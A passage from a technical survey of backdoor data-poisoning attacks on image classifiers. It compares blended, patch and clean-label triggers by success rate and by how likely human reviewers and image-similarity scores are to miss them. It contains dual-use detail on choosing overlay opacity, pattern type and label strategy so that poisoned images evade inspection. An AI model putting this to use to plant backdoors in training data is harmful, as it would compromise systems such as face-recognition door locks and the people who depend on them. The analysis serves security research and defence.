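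The experiment also does not show that noise is a better trigger than a cartoon for such networks, because the noise was four times as opaque as the cartoon in training and two and a half times as opaque in testing. A fair comparison would use the same opacities for both patterns.

Glasses were also less efficient triggers on VGG-Face than on DeepID. On DeepID, 57 poisoned images with medium purple sunglasses gave a success rate of about 90%. On VGG-Face, opaque sunglasses needed 230 images to reach 93.13%, while faint ones reached 85.44% with 577 images and 95.12% with 1,154. When the trigger was a single photograph, five poisoned copies were still enough for a 100% success rate.

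A clean pretrained network therefore makes some blended triggers harder to implant and others easier, and the defender doesn't know which kind the attacker has chosen. Retraining the whole network also removes whatever protection the fixed layers offered. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a cleanly pretrained ViT-B/16, apparently updating all its weights, and 5,000 poisoned images gave a success rate of 99.72%.

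### When classes are unequal

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, which is rare in company data. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2026) tests several attacks on versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet in which some classes have many more images than others. It does not test the ordinary blended trigger, so its results are only indirect evidence of how well that trigger works on unbalanced data.

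The closest comparisons are WaNet and an "input-aware" attack that computes a different trigger for each picture, because both can relabel pictures from any class. On the class-imbalanced CIFAR-10, with a training correction that favours rare classes, the input-aware attack succeeded on 74.83% of triggered images when the target class was common and 97.50% when it was rare. WaNet's success rate rose from 92.16% to 98.09%. With 10% of the data poisoned, the poisoned images could easily outnumber the genuine pictures of a rare class, which would make the trigger the best clue to that label.

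A blended trigger with changed labels should benefit in the same way, since the attacker can also poison images from any class. Clean-label attacks such as SIG often fail when the target class is rare, because there are few images to alter. However, in both comparison attacks the attacker controls training, and WaNet did poorly on the ImageNet subset whatever the target, with success rates of 17.78% to 35.22%.

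Success also depends on the class of the triggered picture. When the target class was common, the input-aware attack worked on 89.15% of pictures from common classes but only 64.06% of those from rare ones. An average over all test pictures would hide such a gap, and results from the balanced benchmarks can't show whether blended triggers have one.

### Larger training sets

The largest training set in these experiments is the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million images. Wu and colleagues tested one setting on it, a PreAct-ResNet18 with a poisoning rate of 0.1%. They kept the rate low because 0.1% is already about 1,280 images, roughly as many as the clean images in one class. The blended trigger succeeded on 98.59% of triggered images and the patch on 75.86%.

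The models with blended and patch triggers had clean accuracies of 69.24% and 69.21%, about 3 points below the 72.33% that Wu and colleagues give for a clean network. This would be an unusually large drop, but they took the clean figure from a public leaderboard instead of training their own clean model, so differences in training could account for some or all of it.

The patch result also looks odd. About 24% of the patched images did not get the target label, but the model labelled only 0.33% of all patched images correctly. A small square should leave most of that 24% recognisable to a model that gets 69% of ordinary images right. The blended result has no such inconsistency, because only 1.41% of the blended images did not get the target label, but it comes from a single preliminary experiment.

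None of these studies trained a model on a web-scale collection of captioned pictures, which can be a thousand times larger than ImageNet. The results therefore do not show whether an attacker would need a fixed number of poisoned images or a fixed share of the data. The 1,280 poisoned images that worked on ImageNet were about 0.1% of its training set. In a collection of a billion pictures, 0.1% would be a million images, while 1,280 would be about one in 780,000.

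In the smaller experiments, the number of poisoned images seems to matter more than their share of the training set. At the same rate of 0.1%, 50 poisoned images gave a success rate of 56.11% on CIFAR-10, while about 1,280 gave 98.59% on ImageNet. The smallest DeepID attacks also worked with a much lower share, about 0.02%. But these experiments also differ in image size, number of classes and training program. A better test would keep the poisoned images fixed and increase the number of clean ones.

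## Why people overlook a faint overlay, and when they do not

A blended trigger reaches the network only if the people who handle the training pictures leave the poisoned ones in. Chen and colleagues expected these people to do so, at least when the trigger was noise at an opacity of 0.2, which the researchers found much harder to notice than the cartoon. They also thought pasted glasses were hard to make out at 0.2. They ran no test with observers, so these are the opinions of a few people who already knew what the patterns looked like.

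What is known about human vision supports most of these impressions, but it also suggests conditions in which a reviewer would see the overlay.

### How much contrast an overlay has

Vision researchers describe how visible a pattern is by its contrast, often calculated as the difference between its lightest and darkest parts divided by their sum. Against a blank background in good light, most people can detect stripes of medium width at a contrast of about 1%. They need more contrast to see very broad stripes and much more to see very fine ones, and stripes that are fine enough can't be seen at any contrast.

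By this measure, even the faintest overlay of 2017 is above the threshold. For example, a black outline of the cartoon, with white on both sides, might lie over a plain grey wall with a pixel value of 120. At an opacity of 0.02, the wall becomes 118 under the outline and 123 beside it, a contrast of about 2% in pixel values. A screen's light output rises faster than the pixel values, so the contrast in light is roughly twice that. At 0.2, the two values are 96 and 147, and the contrast in light is above 40%. Someone looking at the cartoon over plain grey at 0.02 would have a fair chance of seeing something.

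A faint pattern is harder to see in a photograph than on a blank card because the photograph's texture raises the contrast needed to detect it. This effect, called masking, is strongest when the texture is about as fine as the pattern and runs in the same direction. A thin outline can disappear in hair or grass, where light and dark already alternate, but still show on a forehead or a clear sky. Fu and colleagues' adaptive patch is weaker in smooth pictures for this reason. A full-image overlay has the same opacity everywhere, so it is easier to see in photographs with large smooth areas, and an attacker who picks photographs at random will get some of these.

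The reviewer also has no original to compare with. Blending at 0.2 removes a fifth of the photograph's contrast, which most people would notice at once if they could switch between the two versions. Seen alone, the blended picture could be a photograph taken in flat light. The reviewer can only notice things that look wrong without a comparison, such as a line running across a cheek.

### Why noise passes more easily than a cartoon

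At the same opacity, the noise and the cartoon change pixel values by similar amounts on average, but the noise is much finer. On a typical desktop monitor, about 40 pixels fit into one degree of the visual field, so a DeepID picture shown at its actual size of 47 by 55 pixels is little wider than a fingertip at arm's length. Speckle that changes from one pixel to the next is then close to the finest detail a person can see, and the eye partly averages it away. At an opacity of 0.2, averaging over blocks of 4 by 4 pixels reduces the spread of the noise from 15 levels to less than 4. A white part of the cartoon brightens a grey cheek by 27 levels, and averaging within that part does not reduce the difference.

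Colour also helps hide the noise. If the researchers drew the red, green and blue values independently, as their description suggests, the three often push a pixel's brightness in opposite directions, so brightness has a spread of only about 10 levels under the usual colour weights. The rest of the change is fine coloured speckle, which people are less sensitive to.

A reviewer who notices the speckle can easily dismiss it as ordinary image noise. Cameras produce similar grain in poor light, and the Berkeley group's faces came from YouTube videos, where noise and compression marks are common. The outline of a cartoon cat across a face can't be explained this way. People can also recognise a familiar shape from a few fragments, and a reviewer who has recognised it once knows what to look for in the next picture. Because speckle has no shape to remember, a reviewer could look at two poisoned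 images in a row without realising that they contain the same pattern, even though this repetition allows the network to learn it.

The noise is much easier to see when the reviewer enlarges the picture. At eight times actual size, the eye easily resolves each pixel as a coloured square, and a spread of 15 levels would probably be obvious on smooth skin. The noise would still look more like a camera fault than deliberate tampering.

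A trigger can also seem invisible in a research paper because the example pictures are small. In *IU*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the 2025 opacity grid, describe a set of hidden triggers for ImageNet classifiers. They warn that the pictures in their main text may be small enough to have this effect, so they add enlarged versions, in which they say the trigger is still imperceptible. The same caution applies to any claim of invisibility that rests on small printed examples.

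Chen and colleagues also say that, to a human viewer, copies of their single-photograph trigger look similar when their pixel values are randomly shifted by up to 5 levels. These shifts have a spread of about 3 levels, which is what the noise pattern would add at an opacity of about 0.04. The claim of similarity is again their own judgement, but it is easier to believe than their judgement about noise at an opacity of 0.2, where the spread is nearly five times as large.

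### Searching for a rare picture

So far we have assumed that the reviewer is looking at a poisoned image, but in practice someone first has to open it. At two seconds per picture, checking 10,000 photographs takes five and a half hours, and the roughly 600,000 faces in the Berkeley collection would take more than eight working weeks. Companies are therefore likely to check only a sample, or to scroll through pages of thumbnails, where fine speckle is hardest to see.

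A random sample can easily miss a small attack. If a reviewer had picked 1,000 pictures at random from the Berkeley collection, which contained 115 poisoned images, there would have been about an 83% chance that none of them was poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a sample of 200 would contain one poisoned image on average, but more than a third of such samples would contain none.

Because poisoned images are rare, a reviewer is more likely to miss one even when it is on the screen. In visual search experiments, including tasks modelled on baggage screening, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. After hundreds of pictures with nothing wrong, they stop searching sooner and more readily answer that nothing is there. Labelling staff may not be searching for a trigger at all, since their job is to decide whose face is in the picture.

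An overlay that people usually miss in a single image can still be discovered when someone checks the entire training set, because every poisoned image is another chance to notice it. Suppose the set contains 50 poisoned images and a reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing the overlay in each. If the chances are independent, the reviewer has a 92% chance of noticing at least one. Even at 1% per image, the chance is about 39%.

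One clear view of a cartoon overlaid on a face is enough to start an investigation. Noise is safer for the attacker, partly because a reviewer who sees a single grainy photograph has no reason to report it, having seen many harmless ones.

### Three scores for the size of a change

Most papers on hidden triggers support their claims with scores computed by comparing an altered picture with its original, rather than with tests on human observers. Three of these scores are especially common.

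The simplest is PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which depends only on pixel error. It uses the root-mean-square error (RMSE), found by squaring the change in every pixel value, averaging the squares and taking the square root:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMSE}}$$

The result is in decibels (dB), and a higher number means a smaller change. For a blend, every change is $\alpha(k-x)$, so the RMSE is $\alpha D$, where $D$ is the root-mean-square difference between the pattern and the original picture. This gives

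$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{D} - 20\log_{10}\alpha$$

Halving the opacity adds $20\log_{10}2$, or about 6 dB, for any pattern and picture. For the noise pattern and typical CIFAR-10 photographs, $D$ is about 97 levels, which combines the spread of the noise (74 levels), the spread of the photographs (about 63) and the difference between their averages (about 7). The first term is then about 8.4 dB.

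Tajalli and colleagues measured a PSNR of 21.0 dB for the blended trigger on CIFAR-10, which was presumably BackdoorBench's cartoon at an opacity of 0.2. The table lists calculated values for noise. For the cartoon, it lists the measured value and estimates for other opacities based on the 6 dB rule.

| Opacity | PSNR, noise | PSNR, cartoon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42 dB | 41 dB |
| 0.05 | 34 dB | 33 dB |
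| 0.1 | 28 dB | 27 dB |
| 0.2 | 22 dB | 21 dB |
| 0.5 | 14 dB | 13 dB |

Rounding to whole levels lowers the value for noise at 0.02 by only about 0.1 dB.

The two patterns differ in PSNR by little more than 1 dB at every opacity, and lowering the cartoon's opacity from 0.2 to about 0.17 would close the gap. Yet at 0.2, only the cartoon was plainly visible to Chen and colleagues. PSNR depends only on the size of the pixel errors, not on whether they form a cat's head or random speckle.

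SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the two pictures in small windows and averages the results. In each window, it uses the average values $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, the spreads $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$, and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, which measures how closely the two versions rise and fall together:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

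The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by very small numbers. Two identical pictures have an SSIM of 1.

SSIM reflects masking to some extent. With the standard constants, the noise pattern at an opacity of 0.2 scores about 0.90 in a busy window where the photograph has a spread of 40 levels, but only about 0.31 in a smooth window with a spread of 5. Speckle is likewise easier to see on a cheek than in hair. But a flat white part of the cartoon over the same smooth window scores about 0.97, because it brightens the area without disturbing its texture. The cartoon's score drops mainly along its outlines, and SSIM cannot measure whether those outlines form a familiar figure.

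LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both pictures through a neural network trained on photographs and measures how far apart their features are at several layers. A score of 0 means no difference. Its developers adjusted the weight of each feature to match people's judgements about which of two altered image patches looked closer to an original. LPIPS is the only one of the three scores fitted to human judgements, but the people making them could see the original.

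### When a visible patch gets the better score

On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues found that the blended trigger scored worse than an opaque patch on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. The table also includes their results for WaNet, which slightly warps the picture, and for Imagenette, which has larger pictures. The last column is the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and trigger | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Largest change |
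|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, blended | 21.0 dB | 0.784 | 0.0483 | 0.191 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 25.8 dB | 0.956 | 0.0044 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 31.5 dB | 0.978 | 0.0043 | 0.173 |
| Imagenette, blended | 20.0 dB | 0.697 | 0.203 | 0.198 |
| Imagenette, patch | 26.0 dB | 0.981 | 0.0152 | 0.879 |
| Imagenette, WaNet | 33.3 dB | 0.981 | 0.0140 | 0.190 |

The researchers computed ten such scores. On all four of their datasets, the blended trigger did better than the patch only on the largest change, which the blended trigger's opacity limits.

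*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* defines a trigger as an alteration that stays within a small distance of the original image, and it also uses this measure, the largest change to any pixel, to show that a blend qualifies. An opaque white square on a dark picture is a much larger change than a blend by this measure, but a smaller one when the change is averaged over all pixels.

The patch scores well on measures averaged over the whole picture because it leaves almost all of it unchanged. If it is BackdoorBench's usual 3-by-3-pixel square, it covers less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 picture. The measurements imply that it changes each value it covers by about 125 levels, or about 1 level averaged over the picture. The blend changes values across the whole picture, by about 19 levels on average. A cartoon overlay would need an opacity of about 0.115 to match the patch's PSNR.

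A person doesn't average over the picture in this way. A bright square in the corner attracts attention however clean the rest is, and a viewer may notice an overlay from the one smooth area where it shows. LPIPS has the same weakness, even though its developers used human judgements. It gives the patch and WaNet nearly identical scores on both datasets in the table, although the patch is a conspicuous square and WaNet is a slight distortion.

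The scores can also contradict each other. On ImageNet, Lin, Chen and colleagues compared their own triggers with a blended trigger that they call visibly intrusive.

| Trigger on ImageNet | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 19.30 dB | 0.8242 | 0.2969 |
| IU, limit of 26 dB | 26.42 dB | 0.6943 | 0.4144 |
| IU, limit of 28 dB | 28.70 dB | 0.7847 | 0.3190 |
| IU, limit of 30 dB | 30.00 dB | 0.8953 | 0.2799 |

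At a limit of 28 dB, the researchers describe their trigger as minimally visible. Its mean squared error is nearly nine times smaller than the blend's, but its SSIM and LPIPS scores are worse. Someone who relied on SSIM or LPIPS would conclude that the intrusive blend was better hidden.

Lin, Chen and colleagues set their PSNR limit at 30 dB because most earlier invisible triggers scored between 26 and 34 dB. A noise overlay falls in that range at opacities between about 0.05 and 0.13, so by this convention the noise at 0.2 would be too strong to count as hidden. The choice of limit shows how loosely PSNR is tied to human sight, since the range comes from what other researchers had published and is not a measured limit of what people can see.

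Reporting several image scores adds limited evidence because, as Tajalli and colleagues found with the scores they used, they mostly rank attacks in a similar order. PSNR is calculated from mean squared error, so those two always give the same order. Reports also need to specify which images a score describes. On CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend, the variant with a weakened link between pattern and label, has a PSNR of 26.4 dB in its poisoned training images but 20.9 dB in its triggered images. Only the first figure concerns what a reviewer of the training data would see.

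Tajalli and colleagues call such scores "imperfect proxies for human perception". The scores are useful for comparing two strengths of the same pattern, because the smaller change is almost certainly harder to see. They are much less useful for comparing different kinds of pattern, and none of them accounts for the size of the picture on the screen, how long the viewer has, or what the viewer expects to find.

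### What people noticed in tests

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, tested how well people could spot their warping trigger and earlier ones, including blended images. They picked 25 traffic-sign pictures at random from GTSRB. For each method, they made a triggered copy of each picture and mixed the copies with the originals. They taught the participants how the attack works and what traces it leaves. The participants then judged whether each of the 50 pictures was clean or altered, and the researchers recorded the share of wrong answers.

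Viewers gave wrong answers 28% of the time for the warping trigger, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers say this is four times the highest rate for any earlier attack, so viewers were wrong about at most about 7% of the blended images, or three or four out of 50. This is the most direct evidence here on whether people notice blended triggers, and it counts against the claim that they are invisible.

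However, the test was easier than real inspection. Participants knew what to look for, half the pictures were altered, and the set included the original of every altered picture, so an attentive participant could compare the two. In the attack of Chen and colleagues, by contrast, the attacker adds photographs whose originals are not in the training data. The result also applies only to the overlay as it appeared in that test, and a fainter one might have fooled more people.

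People who do well on a test with equal numbers of clean and poisoned pictures can still do poorly in a real search, where poisoned pictures are rare. Participants missed 38.6% of the warped pictures. Since half of the 50 pictures were clean, the overall error rate of 28% implies that they wrongly rejected about 17% of the clean ones. A reviewer with the same error rates who checked 10,000 pictures, 50 of them poisoned, would flag about 31 poisoned pictures and more than 1,700 clean ones. With error rates of 7% on both kinds, roughly what the test suggests for the most deceptive earlier trigger, the reviewer would flag about 46 poisoned pictures and nearly 700 clean ones, so only about one flagged picture in 16 would be poisoned.

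The calculation is probably too pessimistic for a cartoon, because a reviewer could look again at the flagged pictures and recognise the repeated figure. It may be realistic for noise, which looks much like harmless grain even on a second look. Real reviewers would also become more cautious about flagging pictures if most of their alarms were false, and so miss more of the poisoned ones.

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, used a stricter test for a different kind of trigger. They told 20 participants about the typical features of backdoor triggers and asked them to pick the one poisoned picture in each group of five. There were 200 groups for each of three datasets.

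Someone guessing at random would pick the wrong picture 80% of the time. The participants were wrong 80.78% of the time on pictures from CIFAR-10, 80.43% on pictures from ten ImageNet classes, and 79.45% on photographs of cars. If every participant judged all 200 groups, each figure comes from 4,000 answers and would typically vary by about 0.6 points by chance. The results are therefore consistent with guessing. If the participants had noticed the trigger in even a tenth of the groups and guessed in the others, they would have been wrong about 72% of the time.

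Asking whether a single picture is altered can undercount what people notice, because a hesitant participant may call a doubtful picture clean. In a forced choice among five pictures, even a vague impression that one looks odd should improve the score. The results of Xiang and colleagues are therefore good evidence that their trigger is invisible to briefed viewers under those conditions.

Those results don't carry over to a blended overlay. Xiang and colleagues used a program that generates training pictures from existing ones, and altered the program's internal representation partway through the process. The later steps tend to turn the alteration into ordinary-looking detail. Generated pictures also have flaws of their own, which the researchers say make a trigger harder to identify. Neither effect helps to hide an overlay that an attacker adds to a finished photograph.

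The two tests show that training people does not make them good at finding every trigger, and that a trigger's invisibility can be measured. Neither test shows how detection of blended triggers changes with opacity. A forced-choice test with the cartoon and noise overlays at several opacities, shown at both actual and enlarged size, could check the judgement that Chen and colleagues made from their figures.

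### Where the overlay is likely to stay hidden

The attack's inventors could plainly see the cartoon overlay at a blend ratio of 0.2, so it is not invisible, though it could still go unnoticed if nobody opens the image folder. Pictures of 32 by 32 pixels lose much of the cartoon's fine outline, so a viewer might mistake the overlay for blotches or a reflection. On larger pictures, the figure is hard to mistake for anything else.

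At a blend ratio of 0.02 to 0.05, someone scrolling quickly through small, textured photographs would probably miss the cartoon. They would be more likely to notice it on portraits with plain backgrounds, where its outlines have enough contrast to be seen. A reviewer who enlarges a suspicious picture and increases its contrast would have a good chance of recognising the cartoon.

Noise at an opacity of 0.1 to 0.2 will probably go unnoticed at actual size, but at 0.2 it will probably look like grain when the image is enlarged. The claim is more convincing if it means that few people would suspect sabotage than if it means that they would see nothing. Nobody could overlook the noise at 0.5, an opacity the Berkeley group used only in triggered images.

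A higher resolution makes a given overlay easier to recognise, but it may also let the attacker use a fainter one. Chen and colleagues compared the patterns at an opacity of 0.2. Several of the training opacities that worked in the 2025 tests were lower, such as 0.03 for the cartoon on CelebA and 0.1 for noise on CIFAR-10, so an attacker can use an overlay that people could plausibly miss and still get a working backdoor.

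The viewer's task may affect whether they notice an overlay as much as its opacity does. Trained participants who knew that half the pictures were altered found most of the blended ones, but an employee who is naming faces has no reason to examine the skin texture closely. The employee does see each face with its name, though, and can reject a poisoned image for its wrong label without noticing the overlay.

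## The wrong label as a giveaway, and attacks that keep the true label

The main objection to calling the standard blended attack stealthy is that a poisoned image's label doesn't match what the image shows. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to attacks that change labels in *COMBAT*, using the example of a dog picture labelled "cat". Xiang and colleagues point out that making the trigger less visible doesn't remove the mismatch.

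### How much of the target label is poisoned

The wrong labels in such an attack all name the same class, so they pile up in one place. Suppose a dataset has $N$ pictures in $K$ equal classes, and the attacker relabels a share $p$ of them. The target label then covers $N/K$ genuine pictures and $pN$ poisoned ones, and the poisoned share is

$$\frac{pN}{pN + N/K} = \frac{pK}{1+pK}$$

The table applies this to attacks from earlier sections. The shares are our own calculations from the published dataset sizes.

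| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of the dataset | Genuine pictures under the target label | Poisoned share of the target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Faces | 115 | 0.02% | about 470 | 20% |
| YouTube Faces | 577 | 0.1% | about 470 | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 0.3% | 5,000 | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 5% | 5,000 | 33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 5% | 500 | 83% |
| ImageNet | 1,280 | 0.1% | about 1,280 | 50% |

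The figures for faces are slightly low because some of the 470 photographs went to the test set or the attacker's supply. Chen and colleagues used 90 pictures per person in each pass of training. If every picture was equally likely to be chosen, about 18 of the target's 90 were poisoned in each pass.

Anyone who scrolled through that person's folder would probably notice the poisoned images, because they show strangers picked at random. The collection has only about two videos per person, so the genuine frames show one face in a couple of settings.

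However, the reviewer doesn't know which folder contains the poisoned pictures. Checking five pictures of each of the 1,283 people means looking at 6,415 pictures, with about a two-in-three chance of including a poisoned one. Picking the same number at random from the whole collection would do slightly better. Concentrating the poisoned pictures in one folder helps a reviewer who looks at whole folders and can guess which ones an attacker would want. For a door lock, those are the folders of employees with access to most rooms. Thirty such employees would have about 14,000 photographs, which would take about eight hours to review at two seconds each.

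### Why wrong labels survive

Ordinary datasets contain many accidental labelling errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in the test sets of ten common datasets. Their estimates were at least 6% for ImageNet's validation set, 5.85% for CIFAR-100 and 0.54% for CIFAR-10.

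If CIFAR-10's training labels are about as accurate as its test labels, about 270 of them are wrong, compared with 150 poisoned images at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. Under the same assumption, ImageNet has about 77,000 wrong labels, compared with 1,280 poisoned images at a rate of 0.1%. A reviewer who found one wrong label in ImageNet would have little reason to suspect an attack.

Honest mistakes differ from the attack's wrong labels when many errors are examined together. Honest mistakes would average about 77 per class in ImageNet, while the attack puts all 1,280 of its pictures under one label. They also tend to confuse similar things, such as two breeds of dog, whereas an attacker who picks pictures at random may label frogs as lorries. Label noise therefore protects the attacker mainly from reviewers who deal with each error separately. Even those reviewers may weaken the attack if they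 correct the label and keep the picture, because the overlay then appears under many different true labels, which should teach the network to ignore it.

Some labels get no review. In the 2017 scenario, the attacker belongs to the labelling team, so the person who should catch the wrong name may have written it. A colleague who doesn't know the staff can't tell whose face is whose without comparing photographs. Web-scale collections take their captions from the internet, and nobody could read more than a small sample of them. Counting the pictures per label can't replace reading the captions, because the counts in such collections are uneven even without an attack.

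### Keeping the true label

A clean-label attack avoids the mismatch between picture and label by poisoning only pictures that already belong to the target class. *Invisible Poison* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who posts altered pictures online. People who collect these pictures for training then label them correctly, so the attacker needs no control over the labels.

The size of the target class limits how many images the attacker can poison. The class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10 but only 1% of CIFAR-100 and 0.5% of Tiny-ImageNet, so a 5% poisoning rate is impossible on the last two.

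True labels also remove most of the network's reason to learn the trigger. With the usual training loss, the change in loss for a small rise in the target label's score $s_t$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_t} = p_t - 1$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the network gives to the target label. Suppose the target label is "lorry". A relabelled frog might get a lorry probability of 0.01, so training pushes the score up with a strength of 0.99, and the overlay is the only thing in the picture that supports the label. A real lorry might get 0.95 from its wheels and outline alone. The push is then 0.05, about a twentieth as strong. (The probabilities are invented for illustration.) Early in training, before the network recognises lorries, the push is strong in both cases, so a trigger that is very easy to learn can still get in.

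*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) gives the same explanation for text, where the content of a poisoned message already fits its label.

Huynh and colleagues tested an ordinary patch on CIFAR-10 without changing any labels. They added it to half of the target class's images (2,500), and the attack succeeded on 5.49% of triggered images. With changed labels, patching the same number of images produced success rates of 88.74% in BackdoorBench and 100% in tests by Tajalli and colleagues.

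### Blended triggers with true labels

The evidence for full-image overlays is thinner. Ning and colleagues compared their own method with two versions of the 2017 attack on ten ImageNet classes with 500 training pictures each. One version used a picture at an opacity of 0.02, and the other used fixed random noise scaled by 0.2. They discuss the 2017 attack as a clean-label method but don't explicitly say that these poisoned images kept their true labels.

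| Poisoned images | Share of target class | Success, faint picture | Success, random noise | Success, Invisible Poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 65.5% | 29.6% | 98.1% |
| 50 | 10% | 31.6% | 10.1% | 97.2% |
| 25 | 5% | 8.5% | 4.2% | 91.1% |

For comparison, Tajalli and colleagues got 73.5% from fewer than 30 blended images with changed labels, also on ten ImageNet classes. Part of that gap must come from the overlay, since theirs was probably ten times as opaque as the one here. The network and image size also differ. A controlled test would train twice with the same overlay and change only the labels.

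The noise did worse than the picture, although it was much stronger. Ning and colleagues cropped, resized and flipped the training images, which moves the pattern to other pixels. This should harm random noise more than a picture with broad shapes.

Invisible Poison is a kind of blend. A neural network turns the trigger picture into a noise-like image that strongly activates the early layers of a standard classifier. The attacker then mixes this noise half and half with pictures of the target class. Ning and colleagues say the result looks almost identical to the original, but they report no test with observers. Mixing half and half also halves the photograph's contrast, so their claim is hard to accept unless the images are small or viewed carelessly.

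### Weaker content or a stronger trigger

Most remedies are meant to make the overlay more useful to the network than the true content. In label-consistent poisoning, which Turner, Tsipras and Madry proposed, the attacker slightly distorts each picture of the target class to make it harder for a classifier to recognise, then adds a patch. A person still sees a lorry, for example, but the network has to rely more on the patch.

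Choosing the pictures carefully has a similar effect without the distortion. A lorry half hidden behind a tree gives the network fewer features to learn from than one in plain view. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025), which combines the choice of pictures with the choice of trigger, notes that most existing attacks pick pictures at random.

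SIG, the striped signal of Barni and colleagues, leaves the image content unchanged and relies on adding a strong pattern to a large share of the class's images. In Narcissus, the attacker instead computes the pattern by training a substitute classifier on clean data and searching for one overlay that pushes its predictions towards the target class. The resulting pattern acts on the network like a concentrated form of the class's own features.

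COMBAT alternates between training a trigger generator and training a substitute classifier. The classifier learns from pictures poisoned by the current generator, and the generator then adjusts its triggers to work better on that classifier. Each picture gets a slightly different trigger.

Huynh and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10. In the middle column, Narcissus and COMBAT could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels, compared with 10 in the first column. In the last column, every method could change it by at most 4 levels, presumably with 2,500 poisoned images again.

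| Attack | 2,500 poisoned images | 25 poisoned images | Changes of at most 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 5.49% | 0.79% | 0.81% |
| Label-consistent | 65.69% | 0.79% | 0.47% |
| SIG | 69.35% | 0.27% | 0.78% |
| Narcissus | 89.09% | 47.86% | 70.12% |
| COMBAT | 97.73% | 72.31% | 83.20% |

Label-consistent poisoning and SIG need both many images and a strong pattern. The computed triggers do much better, but they require a better-informed attacker with suitable data to train the substitute classifier, whereas the 2017 attacker needed only a picture to blend in.

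A computed trigger can also fool a network that has no backdoor. When Huynh and colleagues removed the part of COMBAT that guards against this, a classifier trained without any poisoned data gave the target label to 91.29% of images carrying the resulting triggers, compared with 6.60% with the safeguard. A high success rate for such an attack therefore needs to be compared with the rate on a clean model. This is especially true of Narcissus, which builds its pattern in a similar way to the triggers made without the safeguard.

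### How well the newer attacks work

Tajalli and colleagues ran Narcissus on four datasets in 2026. The table compares it with their blended-trigger attack, which changes the labels. We again calculated the shares of the target class ourselves.

| Dataset | Blended, wrong labels, 0.3% poisoned | Narcissus, 0.3% poisoned | Narcissus, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 98.9% (3% of the class) | 100% (half) |
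| CIFAR-100 | 88.6% | 33.1% (30%) | 70.9% (70%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 84.22% | 98.97% (60%) | 98.82% (80%) |
| Imagenette | 73.5% | 13.6% (3%) | 86.1% (about half) |

On CIFAR-10, keeping the true label doesn't make the attack less successful. On CIFAR-100 and Imagenette it makes the attack much less successful, and the blended trigger with wrong labels is much more reliable at the low poisoning rate. Tiny-ImageNet seems to be an exception, but the researchers allowed Narcissus to make changes about three times as large there as on the other datasets.

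Attacks that keep the true label are even harder on small datasets. Xiang and colleagues tested several methods on six small datasets, three of them with only 100 pictures per class, and poisoned 20% of the target class. After they tuned each method to stay invisible, label-consistent poisoning succeeded on an average of 2.43% of triggered images, COMBAT on 22.70% and Narcissus on 25.31%. On the CIFAR-10 subset, COMBAT succeeded on 10.77%, compared with 97.73% in its developers' test on the full dataset.

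Their own attack, which hides the trigger in pictures made by an image generator, averaged 71.74% and reached 98.27% on the CIFAR-10 subset. It used more poisoned images because the generator made the training set five times as large. But COMBAT and Narcissus did worse when the researchers enlarged their training sets in the same way.

*Checkerboard* (2026) reports the strongest result from very few images. Its trigger comes from a fixed formula, so the attacker needs no training data or substitute classifier to design it. On CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 10 levels, 20 poisoned images (0.04% of the dataset and 0.4% of the target class) gave a success rate of up to 95.72%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the attack needed 520 poisoned images and a limit of 16 levels to exceed 83%. These are the developers' own figures, and 95.72% is a best case. Narcissus and COMBAT performed differently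 when other researchers tested them, so an independent test on several datasets would be more informative than another high score on CIFAR-10.

### What the true label costs in visibility

The image scores of Tajalli and colleagues show what Narcissus pays for its correct labels. Higher scores mean a smaller change.

| Dataset | Narcissus, poisoned images | Narcissus, triggered images | Blended trigger |
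|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24.2 dB, SSIM 0.818 | 14.9 dB, SSIM 0.532 | 21.0 dB, SSIM 0.784 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.6 dB, SSIM 0.884 | 15.0 dB, SSIM 0.630 | 20.8 dB, SSIM 0.765 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 19.2 dB, SSIM 0.65 | 10.4 dB, SSIM 0.36 | 20.9 dB, SSIM 0.81 |
| Imagenette | 24.2 dB, SSIM 0.861 | 15.0 dB, SSIM 0.615 | 20.0 dB, SSIM 0.697 |

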